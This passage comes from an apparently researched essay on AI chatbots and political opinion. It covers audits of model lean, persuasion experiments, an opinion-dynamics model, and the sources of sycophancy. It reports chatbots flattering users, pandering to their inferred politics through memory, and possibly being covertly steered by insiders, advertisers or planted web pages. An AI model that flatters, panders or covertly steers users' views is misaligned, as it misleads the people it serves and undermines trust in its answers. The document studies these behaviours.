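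All this assumes that every AI has the same *m*. If half of users had an AI at 30 and half had one at 70, they would drift toward two points instead of one. How alike users' views become therefore depends heavily on how similar the major chatbots are.

### Where the major chatbots stand

In the United States, most audits place the major chatbots somewhat left of center, with Grok as a partial exception. One of the largest, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), took 200 questions about 20 divisive issues from Reddit posts and collected the default answers of five AI models. Then 7,434 Americans stated their position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The table gives average approval on a scale of 0 to 100.

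| Answer | People on the liberal side | People on the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72 | 60 |
| Llama Maverick | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 64 |
| Grok 4.1 | 61 | 60 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give both sides | 69 | 68 |

When the researchers told GPT 5.4 to write from one side only, the gap between the two groups was 26 to 28 points. With its default answers, the gap was 12 points, a little under half as large.

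The results behind these averages differ greatly between issues. On school vouchers and on whether the Constitution should protect hate speech, most of the models' default answers pleased conservatives more. Grok nearly ties in the table because its answers pleased liberals more on some issues, including abortion and a universal basic income, and conservatives more on others, including deportation and taxing the wealthy.

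In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 31 models. They had each model vote on bills from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a national election survey. Compared with members of Congress, the models fell between the two parties on the main partisan divide, but on civil rights and social justice the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. Compared with ordinary voters, even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average voter who identifies weakly as a Democrat. A chatbot's overall lean is therefore a poor guide to what it will tell a user about a particular issue, such as rent.

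Audit results also differ because the audits use different questions. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), models' answers to political questionnaires depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the model. The paper cites research in which 25 of 26 models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, an online quiz. But *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that when models are asked to place themselves, their answers are centrist.

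Differences between models look largest when the models are forced to choose, because a model that leans only slightly toward one party can still pick that party nearly every time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a test in which researchers asked two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

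The models look more moderate in ordinary writing tasks, at least in Sweden. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts on 107 issues from the Swedish election campaign. Most models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT stood out for neutral, balanced texts. Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

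In a Washington Post test in the United States, however, ChatGPT overwhelmingly presented left-leaning arguments, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 57% of the time. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. The same answer may count as centrist in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States.

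Grok's political leaning is the hardest to determine. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some evaluations put it with the left-leaning majority, while others call it the only right-leaning model among eight. It may also have changed more than its rivals. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had moved noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

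A single *m* on each issue is still a fair approximation for most Americans who confide in an AI. About four in five of the companion users studied by the Imagining the Digital Future Center mainly used ChatGPT or Gemini, which lean the same way on average. The approximation is inexact partly because, as the Center for Information Technology Policy found, ChatGPT's memory tilts its answers slightly toward the user's own party.

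### What happened when voters talked with slanted models

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found an early sign that a model's political lean could affect users. While Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump, they had 18 models cast 100 votes each, and 16 of the models chose Biden every time. When asked about the candidates' policies, the models also wrote more about the benefits of Biden's and the harms of Trump's.

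The researchers then had 695 registered voters discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. Another 240 wrote down their political thoughts without an AI. Nobody told the models to persuade, but their replies favored Biden even in conversations with Trump supporters. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the task. Those who talked with a model gave Biden 1.5 to 2.3 points more than the writing group did, depending on the model. Biden's lead among participants who talked with a model grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

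If people always moved a fixed share of the distance to *m*, as the opinion model assumes, Trump supporters should have moved most, because they started furthest from the AI models' position. But they raised Biden's share by only 2.5 points, while undecided voters raised it by 4.2. Some Trump supporters disliked what they heard and moved further toward Trump. In another opinion model, the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, which *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) describes, people respond only to positions within a certain distance of their own. An AI with an obvious slant would then draw in people who already partly agree with it and leave the rest where they are, so the spread of views would narrow less.

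Potter and colleagues measured opinions only once after the conversation, and all three models are now several generations old. Later experiments support the main finding that models can shift people's views without being told to persuade them. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people who discussed an issue with a chatbot to get information became up to 5 percentage points more likely to share its position. People who followed politics closely were no less affected than others.

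The six more recent models in *DeliberationBench* also had similar effects to one another. They differed on only one of 12 topics, and that difference could easily be chance. If switching from one chatbot to another makes so little difference, competition between companies may do little to keep users' views varied.

### Whether users' views are actually converging

There is little direct evidence on whether heavy users' political views become more alike. *DeliberationBench* comes closest, and it found that the spread of opinion rose slightly after the conversations. But each person had only one conversation, and with an *a* of 0.02, one month's pull would narrow the spread by only 2%.

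Simulations show convergence more readily. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), simulated users repeatedly consulted an AI authority on a topic and updated their views. On all four topics, their views ended up close together near an extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic they had started out balanced, near 0.5, so convergence need not lead to a moderate view. The simulation is weak evidence about people because the simulated users were language models instructed to consult the authority and update accordingly.

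Real use shows some signs of narrowing. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes an analysis of GPT conversations that found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new versions, though diversity rose in some periods. A drop in the variety of what people discuss with an AI may not reflect a change in what they believe. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues for a theory of the opposite effect, in which models reinforce the view of whoever they are talking to and so have no consistent position of their own.

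A study could settle this by surveying heavy and light users for several years and comparing how the spread of views changes in each group. Comparing only the final spread could mislead, because heavy users, many of whom are young and educated, might hold more similar views to begin with. In a single survey of two randomly assigned groups, reliably detecting a 22% narrowing in the spread of views would require fewer than 200 people per group, while detecting a 3% narrowing would require more than 8,000. A study should therefore easily find a large effect, but a small one could go unnoticed for years.

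### Whether convergence would be a loss

Agreement is a gain if people come to agree on something true. A chatbot that explained why most economists see local land-use rules as a major cause of high rents would make its users' views more alike and better informed. *DeliberationBench* also found a match between AI conversations and deliberative polls, which is another reason to think current models often move people in a reasonable direction.

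Stray and colleagues argue that an AI everyone trusts is better than several conflicting ones, each trusted by one political camp. People who start from the same facts can at least argue about what to do. But Stray and colleagues don't want a single AI for everyone. They say it is a public good to have a number of models that people across the political spectrum trust.

Critics of convergence reply that groups benefit from independent mistakes, because these tend to cancel out. Suppose a housing program would lower the average rent by $60 a month, and three voters guess $40, $60 and $80. Their average is $60, which is correct. Now an AI tells all three that the answer is $70, and each moves halfway toward it, to $55, $65 and $75. The voters are more accurate on average, since their average individual error falls from about $13 to $8, but the group's average is now $5 too high.

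The group becomes less accurate only because the AI's answer is further from the truth than the group's average was. If the AI had said $60, individual voters would have become more accurate and the group would have been no worse. The argument for variety is therefore strongest where an AI is biased or where ordinary people know things it doesn't, such as what tenants in a particular building can afford. It is weakest on technical questions, where many people make the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out.

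Asking the same AI again doesn't replace the lost variety. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three copies of one model discussed questions and reached a consensus that was no more accurate than the average of that model's separate answers. If the tenant and two of her neighbors all check a claim with ChatGPT, they have something close to one opinion rather than three. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same model make the same errors. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT made individual short stories more creative but more similar to one another.

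Many political questions have no correct answer for opinions to converge on. Variety of opinion matters on these questions because minority views sometimes become majority views. In Mansbridge's example of the quarrels over "male chauvinist" husbands, a companion that reflected average opinion at the time might have reassured the wives that their arrangement was normal. *Doom Researching* makes a similar point about science, where progress depends on ideas that seem odd or unpopular at first.

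One advantage of a shared AI is that its company can correct a mistake for all users at once, while millions of separate misunderstandings about rent would be hard to correct. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and that becomes less likely as fewer people disagree with the AI.

### Training chatbots to be even-handed

AI companies try to reduce political slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training that rewards the model for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The company also gives Claude standing instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and loaded terms.

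To measure the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a health policy. Another AI judged whether the two replies were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

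OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, from neutral to emotionally charged, to test for five faults, including one-sided coverage and language that amplifies the user's own slant. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than OpenAI's earlier models. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 3% are political, roughly the share in Zu's largest collection, the rate among political responses could be as high as 0.3%. The tests left out web search, so they don't show whether ChatGPT selects slanted sources.

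A model can score well on Anthropic's type of test and still slant its framing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how models write about matched subjects from the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism, and looked for 38 techniques, including selective caveats and uneven demands for proof. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's type of test but only 38% on symmetry of framing. It listed many harms when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined a general attack and offered to criticize particular laws and movements. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, and a user would normally see only one of them.

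Phan and colleagues also showed that training can reduce the problem. They rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-14B, for answers that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and gave no reward for evasive ones. Its symmetry score rose from 21% to 62%, higher than the score of any large commercial model they tested. But an AI wrote the examples, and if those were lopsided, the model would have learned to treat a biased midpoint as balanced.

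All three tests use AI models as judges, and these judges can differ on what counts as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Any bias that the judges share with the models they grade would not appear in the scores. Stray and colleagues avoid this by asking people. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally, and as highly as possible. Answers that presented both sides came closest to this on 60% of the issues, and people's approval of them was, on average, less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. Some participants objected to any balance, including one who wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

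Researchers also disagree about which stage of training produces the slant. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predicted texts by different parties. The models predicted texts by far-right and nationalist parties less well than those by social democrats. The pattern was much the same before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so Lerner and Yvon conclude that it comes from the original training text. Potter and colleagues, however, found that raw models favored Biden less than the finished assistants did. Both could be right, because later training may strengthen an existing lean. It could also weaken one, as the Qwen experiment suggests, though perhaps without changing how well the model represents each party's way of speaking.

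These tests are better evidence about requests for essays than about companions. Both Anthropic and Phan and colleagues judged single replies to openly political requests. The tenant asks for sympathy and help with her budget, so there is no opposing request to compare with hers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that some bias may appear only after many turns, for example when a user mentions a political opinion in passing while discussing something else. Some of OpenAI's questions only touch on politics, such as whether young mothers are happy, but they don't reproduce months of confiding in a companion.

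Even a perfectly balanced AI could still make users' views more alike. Training it to be even-handed moves *m* toward the middle, which keeps the average from being pulled to one side, but *m* would still be the same for everyone. If the AI always presents the debate as landlords versus building rules, users may come to agree that these are the only explanations worth considering, and hear little about wages, interest rates or public housing.

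Balance prevents the range of views from narrowing only if it also lowers *a*, by letting people weigh the reasons from their own starting views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes research on chatbots that speak in several voices instead of one. Such chatbots could give a tenant a wider range of explanations, but the effect on the whole population would be smaller if every user heard the same few voices.

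## Whether AI companions push people further apart

People's political views become more extreme, at least for a short time, when they talk with a chatbot that researchers have told to agree with them. Ordinary chatbots also side with their users more than other people would, but experiments have mostly not found that they harden users' views. An AI that hardened users' views could increase issue polarization, in which people's policy positions move toward opposite extremes, or affective polarization, in which supporters of opposing parties dislike each other more.

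A companion that only agrees with its user doesn't change the user's position. Suppose the tenant is at 70 on rent control, her brother is at 30, and each has a companion that repeats their view back to them. They stay at 70 and 30, though both may feel more certain. They move apart only if the companions give them reasons to go further, or if the chats replace conversations that would have brought them closer.

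### How training for approval leads to agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores, and such ratings can favor agreeable answers. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off.

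Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on human ratings increases agreement. If raters favor answers that side with the user, the scoring system learns to do the same, and training then makes such answers more common. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores *d* points higher than every disagreeing one:

*odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β·d)*

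Here *e* is about 2.72, and β measures how strongly the training favors high scores. If β·d is 1, a raw model that would endorse a plainly false claim 2% of the time endorses it 5% of the time after training. If it would agree half the time, as it might on rent control, it agrees 73% of the time after training. The same small bias among raters therefore changes the model's answers most on questions where the raw model has no firm answer.

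Ratings don't explain all sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, from raw models to finished assistants. Even the raw models shifted toward an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and they shifted more when that person was a professor than when the person was unreliable. But the raw models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without suggesting another, while every assistant version gave way more often. When the objection named another answer, most assistants dropped high-confidence answers as readily as low-confidence ones. Giving way to objections would matter more in a long conversation with a companion, where a user has many chances to object.

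A warm manner adds to the problem. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. The warm versions' error rate on factual questions was 6.8 percentage points higher. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion, as a tenant might when she is upset about a rent increase and wrong about its cause. Most of the gap was therefore a general loss of accuracy, and the user's false belief and emotion added 4 to 5 points.

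### How memory fits answers to a user's politics

A chatbot with memory can side with opinions the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave several models a profile of each student. When the models gave personal advice, the profile increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory doesn't necessarily make a model more agreeable.

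The students also rated how well the models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Their chat history made the explanations match their views better only when the model had inferred their politics correctly. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude's in 45%.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between a model agreeing with an opinion the user has stated and agreeing with one it guesses from the user's identity. If a tenant writes that landlords are greedy, the model can agree with that statement. If she mentions only that she belongs to a union, the model has to rely on a stereotype of what union members think to agree with her. A wrong guess could push her toward views she never held.

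In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested how far chatbots adapt over a whole conversation. They had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of voter, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and talk with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The simulated voters never named their ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved toward the voter's initial view. *AI Pandering* also reports that the chatbots recommended different news sources to different voters and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. But the simulated voters had instructions to keep arguing until they won the chatbot over or concluded that they never would. Few users are that persistent, and someone who mentions politics in passing puts much less pressure on the chatbot.

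### The Princeton audit

The best evidence on real accounts comes from the Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton, which tested ChatGPT in the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party and voting plans, and the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT. Any tilt toward a participant's side therefore had to come from information ChatGPT already had about that person.

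Each participant installed a browser extension that put the same questions to their own ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or local election news. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the answers on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). The judges had no information about which answers had drawn on memory.

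ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers first measured how much two answers differed when memory was off for both. The difference between an answer with memory and one without it was 0.12 standard deviations larger than this baseline, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The tilt seems to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Users would have trouble noticing this tilt because they see only their own version of the answer.

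These results are preliminary, and the researchers expect the numbers to change as they refine their methods. The audit measured only ChatGPT's answers, so it doesn't show whether anyone's opinion changed. The true tilt could be larger than 0.10, because the comparison misses any effect of a user's full name and rough location, which a model can often access even with memory off. Companies also have the most reason to keep their chatbots neutral on questions about elections, so a chatbot may give a less neutral answer to a complaint about rent.

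### What agreement does to people's views

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on people directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which covers three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their view, a version that questioned it, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and health care.

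People who talked with the validating chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, while those who talked with the questioning one became less extreme and less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), summarizing these experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report that the standard models had no effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a company could cause by making its chatbot more agreeable than of what chatbots do now.

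The third experiment separated validation from information. One-sided facts made views more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. By this result, a companion that tells the tenant her anger makes sense would have little effect on her opinion of landlords, but adding three accurate examples of landlords behaving badly would have more. People also rated the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, so they are unlikely to correct for the agreement.

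A companion's agreement may also affect how users see their opponents. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. After discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI, people were less willing to take responsibility and make up. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint suggests this may be because the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If companions treat political quarrels the same way, a user who supports rent control would hear little about why a reasonable person might oppose it. But the experiments concerned private conflicts, and the findings may not apply to politics, where people don't need to make up with the opposing party.

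Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the main evidence against the idea that everyday sycophancy drives people apart. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest, how much to give away and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary AI and some with a more sycophantic one, while others didn't chat with an AI at all. Participants then made a final choice.

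The ordinary AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked for a prediction, 82% expected the opposite. The AI probably had this effect because even a lopsided answer contains some considerations the user hadn't thought of. The more sycophantic AI brought people together less, but it still didn't drive them further apart than they were without AI.

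The ordinary AI in this experiment was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, so the result probably isn't peculiar to one product. The result may not carry over fully to politics, though. Most people have never thought about how to divide money in an economist's game, so a new argument can easily change their choice, whereas someone who has blamed landlords for ten years has already heard most of the arguments. The conversations in *DeliberationBench* were about policy, and they did not bring people's opinions closer together.

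Agreement could have more effect when it is repeated. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user talking with a sycophantic AI. The user shares a hunch, the AI endorses it, and the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the AI endorses too. Even this user can end up certain of something false. The model shows that such a spiral is possible, but not how often real conversations about politics turn into one.

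### Chatbots that disagree or surprise

Several experiments have used AI to bring people's political views closer together. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 Americans talk for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. One chatbot tried to move people toward the middle of a seven-point scale. It reduced the gap between liberals and conservatives by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, and some of its effect on people's positions remained a month later. In a second experiment, on immigration, the chatbot did no better than human persuaders or a written list of the same arguments.

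The control group's chatbot in Walter's first experiment had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their position, but the gap between liberals and conservatives in this group did not change. The chatbot was also supposed to act as a neutral facilitator, so it may have offered few new arguments for either side. That would fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that validation without one-sided facts does little to change people's positions.

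Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had chatbots argue against the most extreme political view that each of 1,035 participants held. The views became about 0.27 standard deviations less extreme than after a chat about firefighters. Blunt chatbots moderated views as much as receptive ones, which asked questions and acknowledged the other person's points. But people who talked with a receptive chatbot felt warmer afterward toward those who disagreed with them.

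In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, published in June 2026, Kim, Seckin and colleagues varied a chatbot's stated party and its opinion independently. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans choose an issue and discuss it with a chatbot that claimed to belong to one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers used a chatbot that shared the participant's party and opinion as the baseline for comparing the other combinations, since most political talk is between people who share both.

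Talking with an opponent who agreed lowered affective polarization by 5.3 points, mainly because people warmed to the other party, while talking with an ally who disagreed lowered it by 3.1 points, mainly because people cooled toward their own. The second change is less clearly an improvement. People's own positions hardly moved, and nearly all the effects had disappeared a month later. Everyone in the experiment had a political chat, so there was no baseline for judging whether the agreeing ally, the closest match to a typical companion, made people dislike their opponents more.

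A chatbot can also play a member of the other party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (July 2026), Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues had Democrats talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Afterward, these Democrats rated Republicans 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had discussed cats and dogs. The chatbot's views on the environment were further right than those of real Republicans, but closer to them than the views Democrats had imagined Republicans held. In a later experiment, most of the gain faded within a week.

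All these chatbots had instructions to argue, to surprise or to represent an opponent. Companions usually have no such instructions, and a company that added them might lose users. Participants enjoyed and trusted Walter's moderating chatbot less than the validating one, and Kim and colleagues' participants found the surprising conversations less satisfying. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with them over ones that disagreed, and chose the agreeing ones when they could.

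*Designed to Agree* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77% of whom said they wanted AI to get better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also enjoyed the extra-sycophantic model less than the ordinary one and found it less useful. People may like agreement only up to a point, and today's chatbots may have already reached it.

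A companion might also moderate its users' views without arguing. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on experiments with 5,000 Americans, tested an AI that asked people to explain the reasons for their position. People with extreme positions became more moderate than those whose AI had only corrected their grammar, though only part of the effect remained a month later. Asking the tenant why she thinks a rent cap would help is closer to ordinary conversation than playing a landlord. But AI isn't always needed for such exercises. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) found that arguing with an AI was not reliably better than writing an essay alone.

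### Choosing a partisan chatbot

Users could also sort themselves by picking an AI that shares their politics, as people do with newspapers. Brookings describes AI companies as increasingly entangled in partisan politics, which could make their products look like partisan choices. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a test app that first gives a neutral answer to a political question and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones. The menu shows users the slant they are getting, but they can also use it to avoid every other view.

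People who choose chatbots that share their politics would not necessarily move further apart. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, the Financial Times compared the main chatbots with tens of thousands of real survey answers and found that all of them nudged people toward more moderate positions, Grok toward the center-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the center-left. Suppose Democrats average 25 on some issue and Republicans 75, and their chosen chatbots stand at 40 and 60. If everyone came to agree fully with their chatbot, the gap would shrink from 50 points to 20. Partisan chatbots would widen the gap only if they were more extreme than the people who use them.

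Most companion users haven't sorted themselves by political view so far, since they mainly use ChatGPT or Gemini. That could change if a company sold an openly partisan companion. It would attract people who already agree with it, and it could become more one-sided if it learned from their ratings.

### Fewer conversations with people who disagree

An AI companion could push people apart without saying anything political if it replaced their conversations with people who disagree with them. In *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), the political scientist Diana Mutz found that people who have such conversations know more of the reasons behind opposing views and are more tolerant of opponents, but also take less part in politics, partly because they want to avoid friction. Losing these conversations might therefore make people both more politically active and less tolerant.

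Whether AI companions reduce the political disagreement people hear, and by how much, depends on whom the AI replaces. Spouses and good friends mostly share a person's politics, so a woman who confides in a chatbot instead of her husband may hear no less disagreement. If she is conservative and her chatbot leans left, she may hear more. Mutz found that people are exposed to more disagreement at work than in closer relationships. People seldom confide in colleagues as they would in a companion, so many of those workplace conversations may continue even if people use AI companions.

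Evidence on whether AI companions displace human contact is mixed. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic AI made talking with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying, but it didn't reduce the time participants spent with them. If ordinary conversation starts to feel like work, political disagreement is probably among the first things people will avoid.

Many people already avoid talking about politics with supporters of the other party. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked participants to choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and time spent thinking about their own death. On average, participants found the conversation about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death. The figure was 5.1 minutes when the partner was a chatbot playing a political opponent.

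Talking with such a chatbot made people somewhat more willing to talk with a real opponent. In another of the team's experiments, 67% of those who had talked with one chose a real conversation with someone from the other party over thinking about death, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. An AI can therefore prepare people for disagreement as well as replace it. But this chatbot played an opponent, and a companion that takes the user's side doesn't provide that practice.

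### When agreement would outweigh a shared lean

A companion's answer can reflect both the position its model favors for everyone, *m*, and the view of the user it is talking to, *x*. The opinion model from the previous section can include both if the answer stands at *m + k·(x − m)*, where *k* measures how far the AI adapts to the user. The user's view then changes each month as follows:

*x(t+1) = x(t) + a·(k − 1)·(x(t) − m)*

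In the table, *m* is 50 and *a* is still 0.02, meaning that a user covers 2% of the distance to the AI's answer each month.

| *k* | AI's answer to a user at 70 | Change in the spread of users' views after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same answer for everyone) | 50 | −22% |
| 0.5 | 60 | −11% |
| 1 (exact echo) | 70 | none |
| 1.5 | 80 | +13% |

An AI that adapts halfway to each user still makes users' views more alike. Those views move further apart only when *k* is above 1, which means the AI takes a more extreme position than the user.

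The Princeton audit suggests that *k* is very low for direct questions about elections. If Democrats and Republicans stand 3 points apart on the judges' scale, a tilt of about 0.08 points in each direction implies a *k* of roughly 0.05. In *AI Pandering*, the chatbots' *k* came much closer to 1 when a simulated voter kept pressing them. Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbots had the effect of a *k* above 1, but only because the researchers had told them to agree.

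A company could push *k* above 1 by training its companion heavily on users' approval and letting it support their views with one-sided facts. Users can also raise *k* by telling the AI how to treat them or by arguing until it gives in. A shared lean has more influence when someone asks an open question and has no opinion for the AI to echo. Most of the political messages in Zu's logs were open questions like this.

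Both effects could occur in the same person. The tenant already has firm views about landlords, so her companion may agree with her and make her more certain. She has hardly thought about building rules, so she would hear much the same explanation of them as everyone else. Users could then move apart on the disputes they care most about while growing more alike on questions they had never considered. A survey that averaged across issues might show no change.

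## Hidden steering of what a companion says about politics

The slants described so far can arise without anyone intending them. But someone could also covertly steer what a companion says about politics, so that users don't know who is influencing their views or why. An insider has already tampered with a major chatbot's political answers, and several chatbots have repeated a fake story from a Russia-linked group. No covert political campaign through a companion app appears to be on public record.

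### Accident, hidden interest and manipulation

Suppose the tenant's chatbot blames building rules for her rent. Its training text may have leaned that way, or the people who rated its answers may have liked that explanation. Developers don't intend such a slant and can easily miss it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared slanted chatbots with a neutral one and found that even the neutral one moved both Democrats and Republicans toward the liberal side on some little-known topics.

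Or a builders' association may have paid the company to mention building rules. The tenant might have agreed with the reply anyway, but knowing about the payment would have given her a reason to look for other explanations. She would lack that reason whether the undisclosed aim was commercial or political.

Manipulation goes further by working around her judgment. The chatbot might save the subject for evenings when she is afraid of eviction, or act hurt when she disagrees. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines deception as a person coming to believe something false because someone willfully misrepresented it. A chatbot that made only true remarks, but chose them to exploit her fear, would not be deceiving her in this sense, so a ban on lying would miss some manipulation.

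The tenant can't tell these situations apart by reading the reply, because the same sentence about building rules could appear in all of them. An accidental slant can also become deliberate if the company discovers it and keeps it because it likes the result, even though the answers stay the same. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as payments, internal messages or the timing of a change.

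### Who could steer a companion

A chatbot's reply depends on its training and on the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation. It may also depend on what the chatbot remembers about the user and on web pages it finds. Different people have access to different parts of this system.

| Who | Where they could act | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Training, system prompt, choice of sources | Internal records; a similar change in many users' answers after an update |
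| Employee acting alone | System prompt | Editing records; a sudden change that the company can't explain |
| Advertiser | Paid mentions of a product or an idea | Contracts and payments; answers that change when the payments stop |
| Government | Laws, pressure on the owner, or an app of its own | Published rules; refusals on the same subjects; ownership records |
| Outsider | Web pages and posts that a chatbot may find | The planted pages and links to them |

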